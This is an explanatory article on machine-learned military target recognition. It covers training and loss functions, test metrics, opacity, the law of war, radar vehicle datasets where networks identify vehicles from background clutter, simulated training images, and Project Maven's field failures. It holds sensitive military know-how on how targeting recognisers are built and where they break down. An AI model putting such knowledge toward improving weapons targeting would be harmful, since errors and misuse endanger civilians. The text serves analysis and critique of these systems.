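# Machine-learned targeting: training data, opacity and the choice of objective

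## How a learned targeting system is built and used

Machine-learned targeting uses software trained on examples to find, classify or rank the things and people that an armed force may attack. Its oldest branch is automatic target recognition, which detects and names objects in images from aircraft, satellites and other distant sensors. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper about a Lockheed Martin system that helps image analysts, traces the field to the hunt for enemy bombers in radar data during the Second World War. Civilian computer scientists call much the same work object detection and classification.

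Some newer systems work on records instead of images. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes reported uses in which software marks people as possible targets because their patterns of daily life resemble those of people already under suspicion. Image-based systems are easier to follow, though, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Their central part is the recogniser, a trained model that assigns a class (such as "tank") and a score to what a sensor shows.

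### Before learning: templates and rules

For most of its history, target recognition involved no learning. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of 381 military systems, describes software that dates from the 1970s. Engineers store a library of target signatures, and the program checks sensor data against it for a match. The criteria are simple: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine.

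The main advantage of a program like that is that a person can read it. If it picks out the wrong object, an engineer can find the rule responsible. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of everything in advance. A tank seen from behind, half under a tree, in rain, with a log strapped to the hull, doesn't match the tank in the library. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that false detections rose significantly when the weather worsened or the background became more cluttered.

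Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radio echoes collected along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but the image looks little like a photograph. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, traces how researchers have changed the way they describe targets. They began with physical models of how an object scatters radio waves, then designed features by hand, such as texture, and later turned to networks that learn the features from data.

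That last step is the important one, because nobody has to write down what a tank looks like any more. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could still say that machine learning for target recognition had not left experimental research. It has now. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list fourteen deployed military systems with publicly documented uncrewed or AI functions, from American command software to the Russian Lancet, a drone that reportedly finds its own target and crashes into it. (The list does not separate learned recognisers from simpler automation, so fourteen is not a count of the former.)

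### One recogniser, from image to screen

An army might want software to pick out tanks in drone images on a front where the only other vehicles are trucks. It first collects images, ideally covering every season, height, angle and type of ground that the drone will encounter. Annotators then draw a box around each vehicle and label it "tank" or "truck". From then on the label counts as correct, even if the annotator made a mistake.

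The recogniser is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose multipliers, the weights, start out as random numbers. Given the pixels inside one box, it returns a score for each class, say 0.1 for "tank" and 0.9 for "truck". The loss is a single number that measures how bad that answer is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score that the model gave to the labelled class. If the label is "tank" and the model gave "tank" 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a score of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3, and at 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new batches of images until the average loss stops falling.

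This procedure doesn't specify that a tank has armour, tracks or a gun. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so if every tank in the training pictures stood on grass and every truck on tarmac, the model can learn to tell them apart by the ground. Engineers call such a cue a shortcut. Bad labels cause a different problem. If an annotator labelled a truck as a tank, the loss is highest when the model correctly identifies the truck.

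The loss is the system's objective, meaning the quantity that training minimises. It is a fairly crude proxy for what the army wants. Classifying a truck as a tank adds as much loss as classifying a tank as a truck, if the model gives both wrong answers a score of 0.9. But the first error may kill a civilian driver, while the second lets a tank go by. An engineer can weight the two errors differently in the loss, but someone has to decide by how much.

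After training, someone picks a decision threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection. A lower threshold detects more tanks but also mistakes more trucks for tanks. The right threshold depends on how common tanks are and how serious each kind of error is, and the seriousness of an error can't be learned from the training images.

A real system also has to search for vehicles, because its images don't come already cropped around them. In the classical design for radar, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993, a fast first pass discards the parts of a large image that obviously hold no target. A second stage separates targets from natural clutter, and a classifier then identifies the targets. If the first pass discards a tank, the tank never reaches the classifier, so improving the classifier can't correct the error.

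Engineers then test the model on images they held back from training. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a slide deck from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides testing into four layers: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the system together with the people who use it, and the whole on representative missions against realistic adversaries. A score on held-back images belongs to the first layer and is weak evidence about the other three.

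The operator usually sees only a box on the video, a label such as "tank", and perhaps a score. If a tank scores 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, no box appears. The operator has to decide how far to trust the label, probably without knowing where the threshold lies or what was in the training set.

### What the test figures mean

Suppose the test set holds 100 tanks and 900 trucks. The model identifies 90 of the tanks and mislabels 45 of the trucks as tanks.

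| | Model: "tank" | Model: "truck" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Really a tank | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really a truck | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. Recall, the share of real targets that the model detects, is 90 / 100, or 90%. Precision, the share of detections that are right, is 90 / 135, or about 67%.

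For the person at the screen, precision matters more than the 94.5% accuracy, because one in three of the boxes marked as tanks contains a truck. Accuracy makes the model look better than it is because trucks are so common. A program that called every vehicle a truck would be 90% accurate and find no tanks. Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system examines, so the 67% holds only where one vehicle in ten is a tank.

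Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If this model gave each of its 135 tank calls a confidence of 90%, about 122 of them should have been tanks. Only 90 were, so the model would be overconfident. An operator who relied on the 90% figure would expect about one call in ten to be wrong, but one in three would be.

These figures all describe one set of images. If the drone moved to a second front, where crews hang nets over their tanks and pile fuel drums on their trucks, the same model might find 60 of 100 tanks and misclassify 180 of 900 trucks as tanks. Precision would drop to 60 / 240, or 25%, and accuracy to 78%, even though the model's weights had not changed. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Nobody can calculate the new figures unless someone labels images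 from the second front.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues say this brittleness is well documented, and add that performance can fall quickly even with changes a person would expect to be irrelevant. They also describe a less obvious cause. A developer might train a system on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning then fits the system more closely to the European tests, and its performance may get worse in other places, even those included in its training data.

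A larger dataset helps up to a point, but Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to assemble one that covers every aspect of an operating environment, especially a battlefield with civilians moving through it. Zhou and colleagues treat accuracy, generalisation to new conditions and robustness to interference as separate requirements. This seems right, because the model above would be accurate but would fail to generalise.

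### Where the recogniser sits in the targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun summarise in four phases, drawing on several published doctrines. Commanders first set the overall goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, which includes finding the target and striking it. Analysts then assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into each other.

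A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for people to approve. It may describe a situation, forecast enemy movements or recommend an action. Blanchard and Bruun find such systems in use or close to use in every phase except the first, where they think this is still more of an aspiration. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it belongs only to the mission phase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses essentially this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A landmine meets this definition even though it contains no artificial intelligence.

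The same recogniser can serve an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which uses the same hardware in manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage, and in "auto-fire" mode, where it engages on its own. A false identification in an autonomous weapon leads straight to an attack unless something stops it, whereas with decision support a person must first accept the identification and then act on it.

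How much protection this gives depends on what the person does. An operator who approves all 135 boxes from the test above attacks 45 trucks, as many as an autonomous weapon with the same recogniser would. Blanchard and Bruun see automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, as a pressure towards such blanket approval. They see speed as another, since a faster cycle leaves less time to look for reasons to say no. At worst, they argue, the support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

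The cycle also helps identify what went wrong in a bad strike. If a recogniser classifies a truck as a tank, the machine learning failed. If it correctly identifies a warehouse, but an old file wrongly lists the building as an arms depot, the intelligence was wrong. If a commander attacks a correctly identified target knowing that far too many civilians will die, better training data would not have prevented the strike.

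### Why nobody can read the weights

The list of a model's weights and the sums the computer did with them are, in one sense, a complete explanation of why the model called a particular truck a tank. But a single layer that connects each pixel of a 128-by-128 image to 100 intermediate values already contains 1,638,400 weights, and a working network has many layers. Whatever the network has learned about turrets is spread across a great many weights that are also used for other things.

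Engineers call such a system a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its parts why it produced a given output. Researchers can still experiment on it, for instance by covering the turret in a picture and watching the score, which gives them evidence about the pictures they tried. Boulanin and Verbruggen stress that this opacity makes it hard to foresee how the system will react to inputs very different from its training data. The difficulty grows if the system keeps learning after deployment, because its weights are then no longer the ones the testers examined.

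Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity, although the two are often confused. A vendor may refuse to show its weights or training images because they are valuable, and a defence ministry may classify them. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target datasets are often classified and so cannot be shared with the outside experts who work on the software. A contract clause or security clearance can give a reviewer access, but even a reviewer with all the weights can't tell from them why the system produced a given output. Conversely, a template matcher may be fully understood by its makers but kept secret from everyone else.

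The way organisations use a model also adds opacity. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when a model's output in an early phase feeds a human decision in a later one, it becomes hard to reconstruct how the decision to use force was made. An officer may see a name on a list with no sign that software put it there.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) separates two demands that people tend to treat as one. A system should do what its users expect, and it should do so for reasons people can understand. It can meet the first demand without the second. For example, a recogniser might be predictable on a test range, where it is right 99 times in 100, even though nobody knows which cue it relies on. Anyone who wants to use it elsewhere needs to know whether that cue will still be present.

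### The legal rules in outline

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these systems as it does to any other means of warfare. The ICRC's paper explains in detail the three rules that matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive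 compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means that limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the harm excessive. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must also carry out a weapons review, a legal check on a new weapon before they use it.

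None of these rules mentions tanks, but the recogniser's class "tank" closely matches the legal category because a tank is military by nature and stays so. The match is poor for trucks. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which may well also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The match is even worse for people. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is doing so, and the two may look identical on video.

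The ICRC concludes that such judgements are hard to reduce entirely to a quantitative formula. It is campaigning for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, so this is an advocate's reading. Boulanin and Verbruggen go less far, calling it debatable whether a computer could, or should, ever reason about proportionality and precautions. The examples are still valid, since a sharper camera would not reveal what the thief means to do with the weapons. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that developers risk optimising for technical performance, because they can measure it, and not for compliance with the law.

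### Data, opacity and objective

Three difficulties recur wherever armed forces use such systems: poor or biased data, opacity (the "black box" problem) and the choice of objective. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the first two among the risks of military AI. The third arises because, as Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, the more abstract or ill-defined a task is, the harder it is to turn into a mathematical problem.

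A recogniser needs accurately labelled data from every environment where it will be used, which is difficult to obtain. This problem is relevant to radar vehicle recognition (a long-standing research benchmark), Project Maven (the American programme that began with drone video) and Ukraine's archive of combat footage. It is also relevant to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although the faulty label there was an outdated description of a target rather than a label on training data.

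Opacity is the biggest problem for the people who must vouch for a system: lawyers who carry out weapons reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and officials who must decide how much testing is enough under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The choice of objective is the main problem with Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants, and with the software agents that fly dogfights or plan strikes, whose designers must choose what the agents maximise. Most of the cases involve more than one problem. Lavender depends on labels as much as on its objective, and the radar experiments are partly attempts to find out how a black-box system works.

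## Radar vehicle recognition: what the network learns besides the vehicle

Armed forces keep most details of their targeting systems secret, so the clearest evidence of what a recogniser learns comes from public research data. The two main public datasets of vehicles seen by radar are American and Chinese. On both, a network can correctly identify most of the vehicles even after they have been blacked out of the images.

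### How a radar image forms

A synthetic aperture radar sits on a moving aircraft, drone or satellite and sends out microwave pulses. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The radar's motion also shifts the echo's frequency slightly, by an amount that depends on where the object lies along the flight path. A computer combines these delays and frequency shifts over many pulses to form the picture (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*).

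Metal reflects radar strongly, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. The vehicle also blocks the beam, which leaves a dark shadow behind it. Everything else is clutter, the speckled return from grass, soil, trees and buildings. The bright points shift when the vehicle turns or when someone opens a hatch. Some pulses also bounce between the vehicle and the ground on their way back, so the bright points depend partly on what the vehicle is standing on.

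Two angles describe the radar's view of the vehicle. Azimuth gives the side being viewed, from 0 to 360 degrees. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down, from 0 degrees (level with the ground) to 90 degrees (straight down).

### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

In the 1990s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition dataset (MSTAR) from airborne radar images of vehicles on grassland. The standard test has ten classes of military vehicle, including two kinds of tank, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. A network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR,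 and that accuracy on it has reached nearly 99%.

That test is easier than it sounds. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the training and test images show the same individual vehicles, in the same configuration and on the same spots, from almost the same directions. When they trained a network on one T-72 tank and tested it on other T-72s with different equipment, accuracy on that class fell from 93.4% to 71.6%.

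Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A radar carried by a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from minicars to trucks, in five settings (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil) and at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, 14 annotators and two inspectors spent about four months labelling it, and the project took nearly two years. But only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on bare soil, and most flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain.

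### Accuracy with the vehicle removed

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much of the accuracy on both datasets remains without the vehicle. Shaya set the pixels in a square centred on the vehicle to zero in every image, then trained and tested a network on the rest of the image. Shaya also trained and tested a second network on only the inside of the square and a third on the whole image. All three networks used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern design, and had first been trained on ordinary photographs. Each figure below is an average over three training runs.

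| Percentage of images classified correctly | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Guessing at random | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 73.3% on MSTAR is remarkable because only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide remains of each image. On ATRNet-STAR, where the vehicles are off-centre, the position of the blank square might have revealed the class. Shaya tested this by training a network on only the outline of the square. It scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3% on that dataset.

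These figures show that the background is often enough to identify the class, but a network given the whole image may not rely on it, since the vehicle alone is also enough for a high score. Part of the "background" score may also come from the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long, which probably extends beyond the square in some images. Shaya cites earlier work in which a network classified MSTAR vehicles from their shadows alone with 77.0% accuracy.

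For MSTAR, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) largely settle both doubts in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They took eight networks trained on whole images and divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background clutter. Starting from pure noise, they restored the three regions one at a time and recorded how much each raised the score of the correct class. Each region's contribution depends on the order of restoration, so they averaged it over all six possible orders, an average known in game theory as the Shapley value. Clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the total, depending on the network. The network with the best test accuracy, 98.2%, also took the largest share from clutter.

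The grass can reveal the class because of how the vehicles were parked. If a tank stands on the same patch of ground for both the training and the test flights, a network can identify the tank by the patch. Li and colleagues found that each MSTAR class has its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and that this ratio is nearly the same in the training and test images. When they rescaled the ground clutter to even out the ratio, the clutter contributed less, although the larger networks still picked up its texture.

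Something similar probably happened with ATRNet-STAR. Liu and colleagues write that they seldom moved the vehicles because of the time and cost. Their standard test splits the images at random, so pictures of one truck from neighbouring directions, with the same ground around it, end up in both the training and test sets.

Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with warning in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. Researchers nevertheless kept using the dataset as their main benchmark for another twenty years.

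### Moving to new ground

A shortcut does no harm as long as the background stays the same, so Shaya next changed the background. Shaya trained the network only on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. Its accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. The 96.8% is probably inflated, since the held-back images closely resemble the training images, but the drop is still very large.

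Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%. This is good evidence that networks given whole images use the background, because here it was misleading them. The accuracy of the network given only background fell from 75.6% to 6.9% on them. This drop also makes the shadow explanation less likely, since a vehicle still casts a shadow in a new scene, although Liu and colleagues note that shadows are harder to see in cluttered places.

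The shortcut is only part of the problem. Whole-image accuracy fell by 74 points, and removing the background outside the square recovered 8 of them. Some background remains inside the square, which is 80 pixels wide, because a typical box around a vehicle is 45 pixels wide and fills less than a third of the area. But the vehicle itself also looks different. Liu and colleagues describe buildings that shade part of a vehicle and trees whose echoes land on top of it. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes a way to separate vehicles from clutter without hand-drawn outlines. Judging by Shaya's 30.8%, this would help but fall well short of a solution.

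Liu and colleagues ran the same test on ten networks, which scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. The best one had also been trained to outline the vehicle. Changing the radar frequency band lowered scores much less, and the best network still reached 89%.

Shaya found that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, despite the hope that a network with more experience of radar would do better than one that started from photographs. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data before engineers adapt it to a particular task. Its developers hid parts of about 180,000 radar images and trained the network to fill them in. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, between 4 and 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, though the two networks were about equal on whole images. Shaya suggests that filling in radar images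 teaches a network a lot about terrain, but has not tested this.

On the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt scored 22.8%. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt, so it isn't clear which network performs better, though both perform poorly.

### Gaps in the viewing angle

Shaya also measured how well the networks perform when the radar points down more or less steeply than it did in training. To keep the comparison fair, every network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, whether they came from one depression angle or several. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of angles that left at least one out, and tested each network on the angles left out of its training.

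Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-back images from that angle. Scores varied widely around the averages because some angles resemble each other more than others do. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but no network scored above 41.6% at 60 degrees.

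Training on more angles did not in itself improve accuracy. When half of the images came from 15 degrees and half from 30, accuracy at 45 degrees was 63.9%, compared with 71.0% when all of them came from 30, because the images from 15 degrees had replaced more useful ones. Shaya acknowledges that the extra angles might help with a much larger training set.

An army's reference library, the images from which its recogniser learns, will in practice be complete for some vehicles and patchy for others. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15 degrees. The network identified those ten types at 60 degrees 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without 60-degree images of any of the 40 types. Adding 60-degree images of the other 30 types therefore made recognition of these ten worse.

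According to Shaya, the network learns to use the steep view itself as a clue to the class. During training, every vehicle seen from 60 degrees was one of the 30, so the network assigned 89.5% of the images of the other ten to one of those 30. It identified the 30 correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user who checked it on those familiar vehicles would get little warning of the problem.

This could easily happen in a real conflict. An army can image its own vehicles from any angle, but it will have few images of an enemy's launchers and perhaps none of the local delivery vans. If the training library includes tanks seen from above but not vans, the network may classify a van seen from above as a tank.

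Shaya calls such errors confident, but the experiments record only the predicted class, not its score. The work is also limited by having a single author, one main network and one foundation model. The scene and angle results come from civilian vehicles, and the angles are available only in steps of 15 degrees. Shaya recommends that researchers publish the results of such tests next to every accuracy figure. This seems a modest request, since the code is public and the masking tests need only two extra training runs per dataset.

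### The Air Force test of 2021

A US Air Force test offers some evidence that a targeting program's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described the test in December 2021, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. The experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on this data but was 90% confident that it was right.

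This is a severe failure of calibration. A recogniser can be highly confident about an unfamiliar image because its scores typically measure only how well each class fits relative to the others. One class can therefore score far above the rest even when the image resembles nothing in the training set.

Shaya's controlled experiments make it plausible that the change in viewing angle caused much of the failure, but the angle can't be blamed alone, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. The figures are a general's round numbers, given without a count of the images behind them. Simpson blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

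*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that a much more famous story probably never happened. In the story, a network learned to find tanks hidden among trees and then failed completely on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also told the story, but *Detecting Tanks* finds no source for it. MSTAR is a better example because anyone can download the images and repeat the test.

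### Can simulated images fill the gaps?

When engineers can't image an enemy vehicle from every side and on every kind of ground, they might simulate the missing images. They take a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and calculate how radar pulses would bounce off it. The label is always right, and the engineers can vary the ground so that the network can't infer the class from it. The simulation also takes little computation. Camus and colleagues produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

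Simulated images differ from real ones in ways that affect a network's performance. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a careful attempt to reduce the difference. Its makers paired real MSTAR images with simulated ones and adjusted each computer model to match photographs of the vehicle. They included details as small as hatches because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimetres. They kept the simulated ground flat and empty. Networks trained only on the simulated images still did far worse on the real ones.

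Other researchers later raised accuracy on SAMPLE above 90% with better training methods. In 2022, Camus and colleagues made the test slightly more realistic by undoing an artificial alignment between the real and simulated images and adding, for two of the vehicles, variants that did not match the computer models. The best result fell from 91% to 49%, or to 66% if the training images were also shifted at random. The earlier success had depended on knowing exactly which vehicle would be in the picture and how its parts were positioned, which an army would rarely know about an enemy.

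Camus and colleagues then tried to do without that knowledge, using ordinary vehicle models from the internet, some with the turret pointing the wrong way or dimensions wrong by 30 centimetres or more. During training they randomly varied the brightness of the ground, the noise, the image resolution and the position of the vehicle. They also added small disturbances designed to make the network fail. Accuracy on real MSTAR images reached 75%.

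Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, raised this to almost 88% by mixing images from two simulators that make different simplifying assumptions. The 2026 work by Camus and colleagues reached 87% with one simulator and 30 versions of the ground surface. It also found that failing to account for variation in the ground could cost more than 4 points. (The company that employs Camus develops both simulators, so it has an interest in good results.)

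These scores are lower than 99%, but the comparison is unfair because a network trained without MSTAR's grass can't have learned which patch belongs to which vehicle. Simulated training images may work better than real ones when the test vehicle differs from the training vehicle. On the T-72, the 2022 network trained on simulated images scored 77.2%, compared with the 71.6% mentioned above for a network trained on real images of a different variant. The networks also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap.

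Training on both simulated and real images looks most promising. In *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained a network on simulated images and then on real ones. On five MSTAR vehicles, simulated images alone gave 64.4% accuracy and about 45 real images alone gave 77.2%, but the two together gave 90.6%. In another experiment, this approach cut the number of real images needed by half or more. However, the real training and test images came from the same collection, so the network may have learned the familiar shortcut.

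All of these results are for the vehicles and grass in MSTAR, so they are weak evidence of how a network trained on simulated images would do in a city or a wood. Simulation can also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and it needs a reasonable model of the vehicle.

### Why coverage matters more than quantity

More images help when they show the conditions in which the system will work. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the training set doubled. On the mixed-scene test, their ConvNeXt, trained on 68,091 images, scored 96.0%, while Shaya's, trained on 28,800, scored 90.8%.

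Extra images help much less with conditions missing from the training set. Shaya trained a ConvNeXt only on images taken at 15 degrees, and Liu and colleagues did the same with nearly three times as many images.

| Test angle | Shaya: 8,280 training images | Liu and colleagues: about 24,000 training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 degrees | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 45 degrees | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 60 degrees | 22.4% | 21.3% |

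The training methods and test sets were not identical, so small differences mean little. But the larger training set helped most at the nearest angle and not at all at the furthest, which makes sense because another thousand images of a truck from 15 degrees contain almost no information about how its roof reflects radar from 60 degrees.

The number of conditions multiplies quickly. Covering 40 vehicle types from four depression angles and every 5 degrees of azimuth in five scenes takes 57,600 images, at one image per combination. A sixth scene would add 11,520 more, each requiring a real vehicle at the scene and an aircraft overhead. These totals exclude changes to the vehicle itself, such as an open hatch, a turned turret or a loaded truck. Camus and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough real measurements for every combination, which is their main argument for simulation.

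Shaya suggests a safeguard for the viewing angle that doesn't need a better network. The radar records its own angle, so software can calculate the gap between that angle and the nearest one in the training images of each candidate vehicle, and pass the picture to a human analyst if the gap is large. This works only because the radar already records the angle. There is no comparable measure of how much a new wood or village differs from the training scenes, so someone has to collect and label images there to find out how well the recogniser works.

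## Project Maven: accuracy in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for bringing machine learning into intelligence and targeting. It started in April 2017 with software that recognised objects in drone video, and every US combatant command now uses its best-known product, Maven Smart System. As in the radar experiments on new ground, models that worked in one place failed in the next, but Maven's models were being used in real wars. They worked again only after people had collected and labelled new images.

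Most of what is public about Maven's accuracy comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book about the programme in 2026. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the book, Maven's budget is classified and the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson drew on hundreds of interviews, but when discussing the book she quotes percentages without describing the tests behind them.

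### Collecting and labelling the video

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that nobody reviewed some of the footage. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using software to search the footage for objects. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Kraus describes this as rudimentary, but it impressed Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, who approved the project.

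The military had kept several years of old footage, a potential source of training data, but Manson told The Wire China that it was sitting in cupboards and the team couldn't integrate it with current systems. Cukor's staff had to persuade different parts of the military to let them collect new video, including footage from helicopters.

The team first used volunteers from the armed services to label the images, but their labels were poor and inconsistent. Some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

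Inconsistent labels can make a system miss objects that are clearly visible. Suppose 70 of 100 volunteers label a certain kind of pickup "truck" and the other 30 label it "car". A model that minimizes the usual logarithmic loss will give "truck" a score of 0.7, however clearly the video shows the pickup. If the decision threshold is 0.75, the system will never report that pickup as a truck.

The team also had to work fast. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, gives a count of 150,000 hand-labelled images in December 2017 and a projected total of one million by January 2018. Meeting that projection would have required labelling more than five times as many images in about a month as in all the months before.

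Maven later turned to a series of commercial labelling companies, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces the programme's computer-vision models, now has a contract worth about $700 million for labelling alone. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts Palantir's contract to build Maven Smart System at $1.3 billion. The two contracts may cover different periods, but labelling is clearly a large part of the programme's cost. That cost recurs because each new kind of vehicle, terrain or sensor needs its own labelled images. Manson says Maven still has problems with its labels.

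### The first recognisers in Somalia

Robert Work wanted the software in the field by the end of 2017. In December the team installed its first recognisers at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people.

Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, that the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. That should have made Somalia a fairly easy place to start, but the operators there found the software useless and disconnected it.

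The boxes that the software drew around objects flickered because the recogniser examined each frame of the video separately. If a man scores 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next, and the threshold is 0.5, the box around him appears and vanishes within a fraction of a second. The software also marked every object it could detect, whether or not anyone was interested in it. A recogniser with both faults could still do well in a test on still images.

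Maven then sent someone who knew how drone analysts work. This specialist sat with the operators and adjusted details of the display, including whether the marker should be a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. The operators accepted the software after it spotted someone no human analyst had seen, hiding in the bushes during a live raid. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, which means precision was below 50% in the country where the training footage came from.

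### Green backgrounds, snow and sea spray

The models eventually became good enough in desert conditions. In the Philippines, Manson says, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The background was largely green and the objects were different, so we can't tell which change did more harm, and either could be enough to cause the drop. Training only on images of vehicles on pale, open ground doesn't push a recogniser to learn which features still identify a vehicle among trees. Shaya's radar network failed on new scenes for a similar reason.

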